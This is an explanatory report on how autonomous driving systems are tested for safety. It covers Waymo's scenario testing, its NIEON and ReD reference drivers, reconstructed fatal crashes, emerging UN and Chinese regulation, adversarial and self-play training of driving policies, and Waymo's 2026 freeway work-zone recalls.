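Before Waymo's cars drive with nobody at the wheel in a new area, the company tests how they respond when other road users suddenly do something dangerous. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure, which combines track tests with simulation. Most of the scenarios use sensor data that a real car recorded on the track, so they rely less on artificial images than the reconstructed scenes of NeuroNCAP and HUGSIM do. To pass, Waymo's system must do at least as well as a reference driver, which is a model of a competent human driver in the same conflict. A conflict is a situation in which two road users will collide unless one brakes hard or swerves.

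### From crash records to a pass mark

1. **List the conflicts.** Engineers systematically combine types of road user, positions, manoeuvres, road features and traffic signals. They drop combinations that cannot lead to a conflict or that the cars will not meet in the planned service area.
2. **Check the list against records.** They compare it with national crash databases, recordings of human crashes and near-crashes, and data from Waymo's own fleet. The recordings also supply realistic speeds and accelerations. Engineers then add factors that could make a conflict harder, such as low sun or a parked truck that hides a pedestrian.
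3. **Stage the conflict.** Trained staff act it out on a closed track while an instrumented car records it. They rehearse with only one participant moving at a time and mark lines that nobody may cross. Mannequins replace people where the risk is too high.
4. **Make it more urgent.** In simulation, engineers can change the recorded speeds and positions of the other road users, so that a cut-in with a safe gap on the track becomes a dangerous one. If a track cannot provide the conflict, for example because it involves a tram or very high speeds, they generate all the sensor data artificially.
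5. **Run the software.** The new version of the driving system goes through every scenario in simulation. Each software module gets a delay that it exceeds only 5% of the time on the road, so the simulated system does not react unrealistically fast.
6. **Score the result.** The program counts collisions and estimates the probability of a serious injury in each. A collision counts as a serious injury event from a probability of 5% between vehicles, 1.5% for a child pedestrian, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.
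7. **Compare the drivers.** The reference driver goes through the same scenarios. Waymo's system must match or beat it on both collisions and serious injury events in every group of similar conflicts. It must also do so for all conflicts with vehicles taken together, and for all those with pedestrians and cyclists.

Scoring each group separately prevents good results with cars from hiding poor results with cyclists. The collision count excludes impacts that don't involve the front of Waymo's car and impacts that happen while the car is stopped, but the injury count includes both.

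To prepare for driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. Many came from its earlier service in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, but San Francisco required new ones. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as common there, so staff staged conflicts in which someone steps out of a crowd. In another new scenario, a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

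Kusano and colleagues report that the system met the criterion but give no crash totals for either driver, so outsiders cannot tell by how much it passed.

Waymo also checks the simulator against track tests. For each new service, staff repeat about 70 scenarios with a real car running the same software. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and in most runs the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one, meaning it braked no earlier. The simulation therefore somewhat understates how well Waymo's system performs. Because the real car must be able to hit its target safely, the check uses soft dummies, such as mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists. It doesn't cover crashes between vehicles, although 52% of the scenarios involve a conflict with a vehicle.

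### Why the scenarios are neither easy nor hopeless

A scenario helps compare two drivers only if one of them might crash and the other might not. Waymo therefore tests each group of scenarios before using it to judge the system, by varying the reference driver's response time and checking whether that driver's crash rate changes by more than chance would explain.

Suppose the reference driver crashes in 20 of the 100 scenarios in a group, and a slightly slower version of it crashes in 30. The test statistic is

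z = (0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 2.5

This is above 1.96, the usual threshold, so the group can distinguish the two versions. If most of the scenarios were so easy that one version crashed in 2 and the other in 3, z would be only 0.7, and Waymo would add scenarios to the group. This check does not use Waymo's system, so the system's results cannot influence which scenarios the engineers add.

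Kusano and colleagues also argue that adding easy or unavoidable scenarios would not change the result, because both drivers would have the same outcome. That assumption is reasonable for two competent humans but less safe for software. On Fail2Drive, learned policies drove into walls that an attentive person would easily have avoided. Waymo relies on other methods to find such failures, including hazard analysis and simulations that rerun large amounts of recorded driving with new software. In scenarios where the reference driver cannot avoid a crash, a system with faster reactions might prevent it, but a test with few such scenarios barely reflects that advantage.

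### What the method leaves out

The test covers only the original conflict. If Waymo's car swerves into the next lane and a third vehicle hits it there, the result does not include that crash. Kusano and colleagues exclude follow-on collisions because estimating them would require predicting how other drivers react. A system could therefore score better by swerving or stopping in ways that move the danger to someone else.

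Collision Avoidance Testing covers only conflicts that other road users start, and it assumes that the sensors work. It does not weight scenarios by how often they happen in traffic, so its results cannot give a crash rate.

The procedure uses a fixed set of scenarios so that Waymo can compare software versions. An adaptive search would choose new scenarios for every version, which would make it hard to tell whether a new release is better than the last. Waymo searches for unknown hazards by other means and adds what it finds to the set.

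Waymo built its scenario set from crash records and expert analysis, and its own review found large gaps. The review covered 419 cases in which a safety driver had taken over during test drives and a simulation indicated that the car would otherwise have crashed in a conflict started by someone else. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of these cases (25%), including 46 in which a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way that the engineers had not foreseen. The set probably misses less than 25% of all conflicts, because the review included only cases that the system would have failed, and unfamiliar conflicts are likely to be more common among these.

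### The NIEON driver

The reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), is never drunk, tired or distracted. No real driver is like this all the time, since everyone occasionally looks away from the road, but NIEON takes about as long to respond as attentive people do.

People do not have one fixed reaction time. They respond quickly when a child runs into the road and more slowly when a car gradually drifts over the lane marking, because it takes longer to become clear that something is wrong. NIEON represents this with a straight line fitted to recorded crashes and near-crashes:

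response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the first surprising sign to the moment the danger is clear. Analysts mark both by hand, following written rules. With an illustrative intercept of 0.4 seconds and slope of 0.7, a ramp-up of 0.2 seconds gives a response time of 0.54 seconds, and a ramp-up of 2 seconds gives 1.8 seconds. Waymo can make the reference driver stricter by lowering the intercept, and it uses a lower one for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

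*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used NIEON to judge Waymo's system in reconstructed fatal crashes. In this version of NIEON, braking builds up to 8.3 metres per second squared in 0.28 seconds. From 15 metres per second, NIEON stops 15.6 metres after it starts to brake, and every tenth of a second of response time adds 1.5 metres. It can also brake while swerving left or right. The program simulates all three responses and keeps the one with the best outcome. This gives NIEON an advantage over human drivers, who have to choose without knowing how the conflict will end.

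NIEON takes over only when the conflict begins, and it starts with the speed and position of Waymo's system, so the comparison cannot show whether the system should have driven more carefully beforehand. For example, slowing down on seeing a parked truck may be the only way to avoid hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind it. If Waymo's system does not slow down, NIEON starts at the same speed and also hits the pedestrian, so the system's speed does not count against it.

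The benchmark can also change when the software does. Kusano and colleagues describe a release that braked earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians than the previous one, which had braked lightly and passed close by. The new release had more simulated collisions in that group of scenarios, but its earlier braking also changed the time at which the reference driver began evasive action, and the system still met the criterion.

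### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo released the study by Scanlon and colleagues in 2022, and SAE International, an engineering and standards organisation, published it in April 2026. The main results are the same in both versions, so they describe software that is now about four years old.

The study began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs, witness statements and vehicle data recorders, without knowing who would use the reconstructions or why. Scanlon and colleagues then replaced one of the original drivers with Waymo's system, leaving out vehicles too unlike Waymo's minivan and roads outside Waymo's service. These exclusions left 72 crashes and 91 roles, because in some crashes the system could replace either driver.

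In 52 of these roles, the original driver had started the conflict, for example by running a red light. Waymo's system did not repeat the mistake in any of them. In the other 39, the system had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 20 of those crashes without braking or steering urgently, and in three others another vehicle hit it from behind. The remaining 16 required urgent action and are the only ones that allow a comparison with NIEON.

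| Type of conflict | Conflicts | Prevented by Waymo's system | Prevented by NIEON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, cyclist or head-on | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Junction | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 16 | 12 | 10 |

In all six crashes that NIEON failed to prevent, another driver had turned left across its path. In three of them, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before impact. Waymo's system responded earlier, which Scanlon and colleagues identify as the main reason it did better.

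They also estimated how much each driver reduced the risk of serious injury:

risk reduction = 1 − (total injury probability in the simulations / total in the original crashes)

Across the 16 conflicts, Waymo's system reduced injury risk by 93% and NIEON reduced it by 84%. The remaining risk came entirely from the crashes they did not prevent, four for Waymo's system and six for NIEON. In one of those six, NIEON did slightly worse than the driver in the original crash. That driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while NIEON started at exactly the limit and did not slow down in time.

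### What a difference of two can support

Waymo's system crashed in four of the 16 conflicts, and NIEON crashed in the same four and two more. The two drivers therefore had different outcomes in only two conflicts. If they were equally good, each of those two would be like a coin toss, and the chance that both went the same way would be

2 × (1/2)² = 50%

This result is no evidence that either driver prevents more crashes than the other. Statistical significance at the usual 5% level would have required at least six conflicts in which only one driver prevented the crash, and it would have had to be the same driver each time. The prevention rates are also very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 48% to 93% for Waymo's system and 35% to 85% for NIEON.

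The injury results are stronger. Waymo's system had the lower injury risk in all six conflicts in which at least one of the drivers crashed, and the same calculation gives 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3.1%. But all six were left turns across the car's path, so they support the claim that Waymo's system reacted sooner than NIEON to this one mistake by other drivers, not a general claim about avoiding collisions.

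The choice of crashes further limits the result, because a database of fatal crashes contains only conflicts that people failed to resolve. It will seldom include situations that human drivers handle easily but that confuse the software. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that automated vehicles may get into conflicts that human drivers don't. The reconstructions also leave out most of the surrounding traffic, which makes swerving easier than it might have been on the road.

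Waymo employees carried out the comparison using Waymo's driving software, simulator and reference driver. The outside firm's work protects the reconstructions from bias, but not the later steps. Other groups would need access to the company's software to repeat the study.

Even so, the conflicts are more credible than those from most adversarial generators, because people really drove this way. The study also shows how much depends on what happens before a conflict. Waymo's system avoided 12 crashes by urgent action and 20 by driving normally, and the comparison with NIEON excludes those 20.

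### ReD, a driver that changes its mind

In 2026, Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON. NIEON responds once, with a manoeuvre chosen in hindsight, whereas ReD keeps revising its plan as the conflict develops. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) describes the research behind ReD.

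Active inference is a neuroscience theory that people and animals act so that what they observe stays close to what they expect and prefer. A driver expects to keep moving, stay in the lane and not crash. If another car makes a crash likely, the current plan no longer leads to the expected future, so the driver looks for a plan that does. The model repeats five steps every 0.2 seconds.

1. **Perceive.** People judge an approaching car partly by how fast it grows in their field of view. This rate is roughly its width × closing speed / distance², and the simulated driver cannot detect a rate below 0.00215 radians per second. If a car 1.72 metres wide is getting closer by 5 metres per second, the driver notices only within about 63 metres.
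2. **Predict.** The model generates 75 possible futures for the other car and favours those in which it obeys the rules of the road. Once the car breaks a rule, the model stops assuming that it will obey.
3. **Accumulate surprise.** At each step, the model calculates how far the expected results of the current plan fall short of the best possible ones. It multiplies this shortfall by a constant and adds it to a running total. When the total reaches 1, the driver drops the plan. A total that grows by 0.1 per step takes two seconds to get there, and one that grows by 0.5 takes 0.4 seconds, so urgent conflicts produce faster responses.
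4. **Replan.** The model compares new plans for the next six seconds, using the cross-entropy method. It picks the one with the lowest "expected free energy", which means the plan that best fits the driver's preferences and is most likely to provide useful information.
5. **Act.** The driver carries out the first part of the plan. Moving a foot between the accelerator and the brake takes 0.2 seconds.

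In one simulated run, the car ahead braked suddenly. The driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to change pedals, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three kinds of conflict. They adjusted 13 parameters by hand to fit the first two, in which a car ahead brakes or an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested the model without further adjustment on the third, in which a car turns right in front of the driver without giving way. Fifty-two people had faced this third conflict in a Canadian driving simulator, and the model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. The model also reproduced the pattern of crashes, which were rare if the turning car had first stopped at the line and common if it had not.

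The model's success in a conflict not used to tune it is good evidence that it captures something general about how people respond. Schumann and colleagues also removed parts of the model one at a time, and none of the seven simpler versions matched people as well across all three conflicts. Some mismatches remained. When the oncoming car crossed only slightly into the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

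The evidence covers a narrow range of situations. Each test had one other vehicle, which did not react to the driver, and all the detailed comparisons used simulator studies from Britain and Canada. None involved a pedestrian, a cyclist or bad weather. Four of the seven researchers worked for Waymo, which also paid for part of the work at Delft University of Technology. The research code is available for academic use, so other groups can test the model, but not Waymo's driving system.

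An accurate model of human drivers may not make a good pass mark. In one version of the oncoming-car test, the other car headed almost straight at the driver. Most human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. When Schumann and colleagues increased the number of plans the model evaluated tenfold, it crashed in 52%. They kept the lower planning capacity because it fits human behavior better. That is the right choice for psychology, but it means a driving system could crash in about four out of five such conflicts and still match the reference driver.

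Waymo presents ReD as a benchmark for a careful and competent driver, and says it can also represent how such a driver anticipates trouble. That could fix NIEON's largest weakness, its inherited speed and position. But the published comparisons with people cover only how people respond to conflicts that another driver starts. Waymo's announcement also doesn't give the settings Waymo uses in its own tests, and those settings determine how hard the test is to pass.

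### The careful driver in regulation

Regulators have adopted the same idea in less detail. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the January draft required a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver".

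The rules are a Global Technical Regulation and a separate UN Regulation, number 185. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 is still not in force. In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The rules may change soon. According to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, Australia, Canada, China and other countries proposed in November to authorise amendments to both texts.

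An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping bases some of its requirements on a driver model with a fixed response time. The new rules leave more to the manufacturer. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, requires virtual, track and road tests and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe. In UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the "competent and careful" standard, and accepted reference drivers as one approach among several. The wider guidance was still a draft in the spring and was due for discussion in September.

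This flexibility matters because the choice of model driver can change the verdict. For 24% of the crashes in the study by Xiao and colleagues, whether the crash was judged avoidable depended on which of three model drivers was used. A manufacturer that may choose its own reference driver can choose a lenient one, so an authority needs to see the response times, the scenarios and the results for each group, as well as the final verdict.

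China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 (SESEC, *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*) and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 (Xiao and Ge, 2026, *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*). The standard applies to Level 3 systems, which can ask a person to take over, and to Level 4 systems, which do not need one within their operating area. IGARR's *China*, a summary from March 2026, lists a safety case assessment and conformity tests among the standard's methods. A comparison with a reference driver could be part of that safety case.

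In the United States, Waymo says it is working with regulators and standards organisations such as SAE International towards a consensus on how to use reference drivers. It has more experience with them than most, but it also has an interest in the outcome, since its own cars would have to meet the standard.

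## Does training on hostile scenarios make a policy safer?

A simulated attack may expose a real weakness in a policy, or only a quirk of the search that found it. Retraining the policy on the attack helps to distinguish the two. If the weakness is real, the retrained policy should also crash less often under other attacks and in ordinary traffic. If the policy has only learned to avoid one adversary's maneuvers, the improvement should disappear when the adversary changes.

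### The min-max objective

Adversarial training usually starts from this objective:

max over θ of [min over ψ of J(θ, ψ)]

θ is the weights of the driving policy, ψ is the weights of the adversary, and J is the policy's expected total reward against that adversary. The inner minimum selects the adversary against which the policy does worst, and the outer maximum selects the policy that does best against its worst-case adversary.

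Suppose policy A scores 50 in ordinary traffic and 10 against its worst adversary, while policy B scores 46 and 35. B ranks higher under the worst-case objective, however rarely the adversary's behaviour occurs on real roads. Adversarial training could therefore make ordinary driving worse, so tests in ordinary traffic matter as much as tests against adversaries.

ADV-0, the method from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, gives the adversary the negative of the policy's reward. The policy earns 1 point for every metre of progress, a small bonus for speed and 10 points for reaching its destination. It loses 10 points for crashing or leaving the road. ADV-0 alternates between improving the adversary and improving the policy, because the simulator doesn't provide the gradients needed to solve the objective directly.

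### Reweighting ordinary traffic

ADV-0 keeps the adversary close to a traffic prior. The best adversary under this restriction chooses each movement with probability

P(movement) ∝ P_prior(movement) × e^(−J/τ)

The temperature τ sets how strongly the policy's losses count. The table applies the formula to the three movements from the CAT example, with illustrative rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

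| Movement | Prior probability | Policy's reward | Share, τ = 1 | Share, τ = 0.1 | Share, τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.90 | 0.9 | 86.8% | 27.7% | 0% |
| Drifts towards the ego vehicle's lane | 0.09 | 0.6 | 11.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| Cuts in sharply | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.4% | 16.8% | 94.3% |

The adversary drives almost like ordinary traffic at a high temperature and nearly always chooses the most damaging movement at a very low one.

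The formula covers every possible path, which is too many to calculate, so ADV-0 approximates it.

1. As in CAT, a network proposes 32 paths for another vehicle.
2. The program compares each path with the policy's last five runs, again as in CAT, but estimates the policy's reward instead of the chance of a collision.
3. It forms pairs of paths that are at least 2 metres apart and whose estimated rewards differ by more than 5 points. In each pair, the path that leaves the policy with less reward is the winner.
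4. It adjusts the network to make winners more likely and losers less likely.
5. The policy trains in scenes where the program picks one of 32 new candidates at random, with probability proportional to e^(−J/τ).
6. After a set number of steps, the program ranks new pairs against the improved policy and updates the network again.

Step 4 minimises this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(τ × [log(G(winner) / G₀(winner)) − log(G(loser) / G₀(loser))])

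G is the probability the network now assigns to a path, G₀ is the probability it assigned before any updates, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the winner is now twice as likely as it was originally and the loser half as likely, the bracket equals log 4, about 1.39. Comparing with G₀ helps keep the network close to recorded traffic. Developers use the same technique, direct preference optimisation, to train language models on human preferences, but in ADV-0 the rankings come from a calculation.

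How well the adversary works depends on how accurate the estimated rewards are. ADV-0's developers checked the estimates against 12,800 full simulations in which the policy could react. The estimates correctly ordered 80% of the pairs of paths whose rewards clearly differed, and identified the most damaging of the 32 paths 61% of the time. The policy averaged 29.9 points against paths chosen using the estimates, 27.6 against the most damaging paths and 43.2 against random ones. Compared with random paths, the chosen paths therefore lowered the score by about 85% as much as the most damaging ones did.

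### Tests against other adversaries

To test whether the gains carry over, the developers trained policies in five ways and ran each in five kinds of traffic. They used six reinforcement learning algorithms with five random starts each. The table gives the average crash rates.

| Training | Plain replay | ADV-0 attack | CAT attack | SAGE attack | Heuristic attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
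| Plain replay | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% | 32.0% |
| Heuristic | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0, network not updated | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 25.8% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% | 24.0% |

Both predictions hold. Compared with training on plain replay, ADV-0 training reduced crashes by 24% in plain replay, by 23% under ADV-0's own attack, and by 22% and 30% under the SAGE and heuristic attacks, which were not used in training. The improvement was therefore not limited to the attack used in training. The ADV-0 policies also completed more of their routes, 71.0% on average compared with 64.4%, so they did not avoid crashes by standing still.

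CAT training also helps, though less, with an average crash rate 4.1 points below that of replay training. The developers of a competing method reported this result, and they had no reason to overstate CAT's benefit.

Training on an attack was not always the best defence against it. Under the CAT attack, policies trained with ADV-0 crashed less than policies trained with CAT. Under the heuristic attack, policies trained on that attack failed more often than policies trained with CAT or ADV-0. The heuristic attack was probably milder in this test than in the earlier comparison of attacks, because a policy trained on plain replay with PPO crashed in 38.1% of its scenes in this test and 69.6% in the earlier one.

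Policies trained with ADV-0 still crashed in 28.9% of runs under its own attack and in about one in six scenes under plain replay. The reward figures show that the attack test used the attack network as it was before its ranked-pair updates. Against the updated network, the policies' average reward was another 2.5% lower.

Updating the adversary is the newest part of the method, but its benefit is less certain than the benefit of adversarial training as a whole. It lowered the average crash rate by only 1.8 points, and more than half of this improvement came from one of the six algorithms, TD3. TD3 policies trained with the updates crashed in 25.5% of runs, compared with 31.4% for those trained without them. When the developers ranked the pairs only once, against the untrained policy, and then froze the adversary, crashes rose to 37.8%. This was higher than the 34.4% for plain replay, which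 suggests that training against an adversary built for a policy's early mistakes can be worse than training without one.

The five tests are also fairly similar. Each attack changes the path of only one vehicle, so the tests cannot show whether adversarial training would help a policy facing a wall or a pile of hay bales. Nor can they show whether it would help a camera-based policy, because the tested policies receive their own speed and heading, route directions and 30 simulated distance measurements with a range of 50 metres.

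ADV-0 can also fine-tune planners that learned by imitation, such as PlanTF and SMART. It cut the average crash rate from 35.7% to 26.3% for PlanTF and from 39.6% to 30.5% for SMART. Most of the improvement was in scenarios with attacks. In plain replay, the crash rate fell only from 22.0% to 19.9% for PlanTF and from 25.5% to 23.0% for SMART, which is within the variation between runs.

### Hazards from real recordings

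Generated attacks may share features that real hazards lack. ADV-0's developers therefore searched recorded traffic for dangerous or unusual scenes that the policies had not trained on. They chose four categories: a time to collision (TTC) under 0.4 seconds, a post-encroachment time under 1 second, very hard braking or abrupt changes in acceleration, and rare patterns of movement. The table shows averages over the four categories when the surrounding traffic could react.

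| Training | Near misses | Time in which avoiding a crash needs hard braking | Lowest TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 89.5% | 69.7% | 0.59 s |
| CAT | 83.0% | 44.8% | 0.83 s |
| Heuristic | 74.5% | 48.8% | 0.86 s |
| ADV-0 | 63.5% | 33.7% | 0.99 s |

Hard braking here means deceleration of more than 6 metres per second squared. ADV-0 training has the best figure in every column, and the detailed results for each category give the same averages. But when the other cars repeated their recorded movements, the lowest TTC was slightly higher with heuristic training (1.60 seconds) than with ADV-0 training (1.53 seconds).

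The developers do not report crash rates for these scenes, which is the main gap in this evidence. They define a near miss as coming dangerously close without colliding, so a policy could lower its near-miss rate by turning near misses into crashes. The lower need for hard braking makes that unlikely but does not rule it out. The categories are also small, at 3.2% to 7.4% of the recordings. If the developers searched the same 500 scenes they used elsewhere, each category contains about 16 to 37 scenes.

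### The theoretical guarantee

The developers also prove a lower limit on the policy's reward in real traffic:

J(real traffic) ≥ J(adversary) − [γ × V × √2 / (1 − γ)] × √D

V is the largest total reward possible. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the adversary departs from the traffic prior. A divergence of 0.01 is very small, about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. With this divergence and a discount factor of 0.99, the subtracted term is

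(0.99 × V × 1.414 / 0.01) × √0.01 ≈ 14V

Even a policy with a perfect score against the adversary would be guaranteed a total reward of only V − 14V = −13V. The total reward cannot fall below −V anyway, so this guarantee adds no information. It would be informative only for a divergence below about 0.0002. The developers report a "KL drift" of 0.27 for ADV-0 after 2 million training steps. If that is the divergence in the formula, the subtracted term is about 73V.

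The case for ADV-0 rests on its experiments, because its proof would not support adversarial training even if the divergence were smaller. The subtracted term disappears when the adversary drives exactly like the traffic prior, so the guarantee is tightest when there is no adversary. The proof also assumes that the prior closely matches real traffic, which a developer would want to establish.

### When the adversary is too strong

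ADV-0's policies did better at a temperature of 0.1 than at very low temperatures, where the program always picks the most damaging path, as the min-max objective requires if taken literally. The developers suggest that an overly aggressive adversary overwhelms the policy early in training. Results were also worse at a temperature of 5, where the attacks were close to random.

Harder scenarios might teach less partly because some crashes are unavoidable. Suppose a policy loses 10 points whether it brakes, swerves or carries on. The result contains no information about which action is best. If such crashes are common, the policy may learn to drive slowly everywhere because nothing else helps.

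*From Attacks to Curricula* addresses this concern with a training method called AlignADV. It counts an attack as solvable if the rule-based expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85% of the route. It then pairs each solvable path with an unsolvable one and trains CAT's path generator to prefer the solvable path, using the same kind of loss as ADV-0. The number of unsolvable attacks fell from 606 to 20, while the average lowest TTC stayed at 0.58 seconds, so the remaining attacks were about as close as before.

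AlignADV also chooses scenes to suit the policy's current ability. Every 25,000 steps, it records how the policy steers and accelerates in 149 standard situations. A second network combines this "behavioural fingerprint" with data from earlier runs to predict the probability p that the policy will succeed in each scene. The program then samples scenes in proportion to 1 − p, so a scene with a 20% chance of success comes up four times as often as one with an 80% chance. The predictions were right 73% of the time overall, and 88.5% of the time for the 10% of cases with the lowest predicted chance of success.

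The developers trained policies on 382 recorded scenes and tested them on 98 others.

| Training | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Crashes, under attack | Route completed, ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% |
| Solvable attacks only | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% |
| Solvable attacks and predicted ability | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% |

These results are weak evidence that training on unsolvable scenarios harms normal driving. The policies trained with unfiltered CAT attacks crashed less often in ordinary traffic than those trained on replay, and they completed slightly more of their routes. Removing the unsolvable attacks lowered the crash rate by a further 1.2 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. A small effect is to be expected, because the expert could already solve 96% of CAT's attacks. The developers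 cite another study for the claim that unsolvable scenarios cause harm. A generator that produced many more of them might still make normal driving worse.

The choice of scenes made a larger difference. With the same solvable attacks, choosing scenes by the predictions lowered the crash rate in ordinary traffic by 3 points compared with random selection. Choosing them by fixed difficulty scores or by the policy's past results brought almost no improvement.

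AlignADV's headline result, a 40.6% reduction in training steps, is sensitive to the choice of crash-rate threshold. It compares how many steps each method needed to bring the crash rate below 16%, and CAT's final rate was 15.95%. If the threshold had been slightly lower, CAT might never have reached it, in which case the reduction could not have been calculated.

### Other ways to recycle failures

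Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, also feed failures back into training, but their attacks involve several vehicles. Their program finds cars that repeatedly come close to colliding with one another, and a small language model discards those that could not plausibly threaten the ego vehicle. The program then arranges the rest in a chain. For example, a distant car might put pressure on a second one, which forces a third into the ego vehicle's path. A diffusion model generates the movements, and an intensity setting controls how aggressive they are. The intensity starts low and increases during training as the ego vehicle improves.

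After retraining, failures fell by 30% to 37.5% in a separate set of test scenes. In the scenes used to tune the method, they fell by 100% at low intensity and 43% at higher intensity, so much of the improvement did not carry over. The retrained driver was a rule-based planner, so the result is weak evidence about learned policies. Guo and colleagues report that it became more conservative in unfamiliar scenes, but they did not measure how far it got along its route, so it may have avoided some crashes simply by making less progress.

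COSTER, the generator that works backwards from a crash, does not target the weaknesses of a particular policy. Kim and Choi report that training on its scenarios reduced collisions by 31% in dangerous scenes from Waymo's recordings and improved task completion. Training on plausible crashes therefore seems to help even when they are not tailored to the policy. The 31% reduction cannot be compared directly with ADV-0's result because the tests differ.

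The evidence for adversarial training is also less independent than the number of papers suggests. ADV-0, AlignADV and the method of Guo and colleagues all come from groups at Tongji University and share a co-author, Jian Sun.

### Learning from other learners

Self-play needs no designed adversary. Copies of one policy drive all the vehicles in a simulation and learn from their encounters. Early in training, the other cars swerve, stop and cut in because they drive badly, and their driving improves as the policy learns. The difficulty therefore rises without the extra mechanisms that ADV-0 and AlignADV need to raise it.

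In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) tried this by training a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without any recorded human driving. The policy then achieved the best results at the time on three driving benchmarks, and in simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

Hostile scenarios may add much less to a policy that has already driven billions of kilometres than they did to ADV-0's policies. Those policies trained for 1 million steps of a tenth of a second, or about 28 hours of driving. At an average of 10 metres per second, that is 1,000 kilometres, less than a millionth of the distance in the self-play experiment. A policy with so little practice has a lot to learn from any difficult situation. The published comparisons with replay and CAT do not test whether hostile scenarios help as much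 after far more training.

Self-play is also limited because every driver in it loses reward by crashing. The policy therefore meets clumsy and impatient drivers but none that try to cause a collision. These drivers have no incentive to brake repeatedly to provoke a crash, as the adversary trained by Kuutti and colleagues did. Developers could combine the two methods by training first with self-play and then adding a few hostile drivers. To find out whether the second stage helps, they would have to compare it with the same amount of additional self-play.

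## What robotaxis have done on public roads

Robotaxis on public roads encounter flooded streets, closed lanes and aggressive drivers that no tester arranged. In the United States, the companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and file a recall when they find a safety defect. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update to the company's own cars. The filings describe complete driving systems and rarely specify whether a fault was in a neural network or a hand-written rule, so they are only indirect evidence about learned policies.

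### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of its cars driving into freeway work zones, spread over three days. One car drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off the next lane and entered the roadworks. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger whose car drove through a work zone that month remembers construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and says the car sped up.

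Waymo said its cars entered freeway work zones because the system failed to recognise the zone, put avoiding another freeway hazard ahead of staying out, or both. It did not say how many entries each cause explains. A car that put avoiding another hazard first could have detected every cone and still entered the zone.

After the April entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures, but more entries followed in May. Waymo then stopped freeway trips, recalled the 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a person at the wheel, and changed the software. The new version was meant to recognise work zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car if it might be in one. Remote staff could also help more. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

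The repair did not solve the problem. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. It cited three cars that entered an active closure on Route 101, and another that tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country and filed a new recall on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo was still working on the remedy the next day. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

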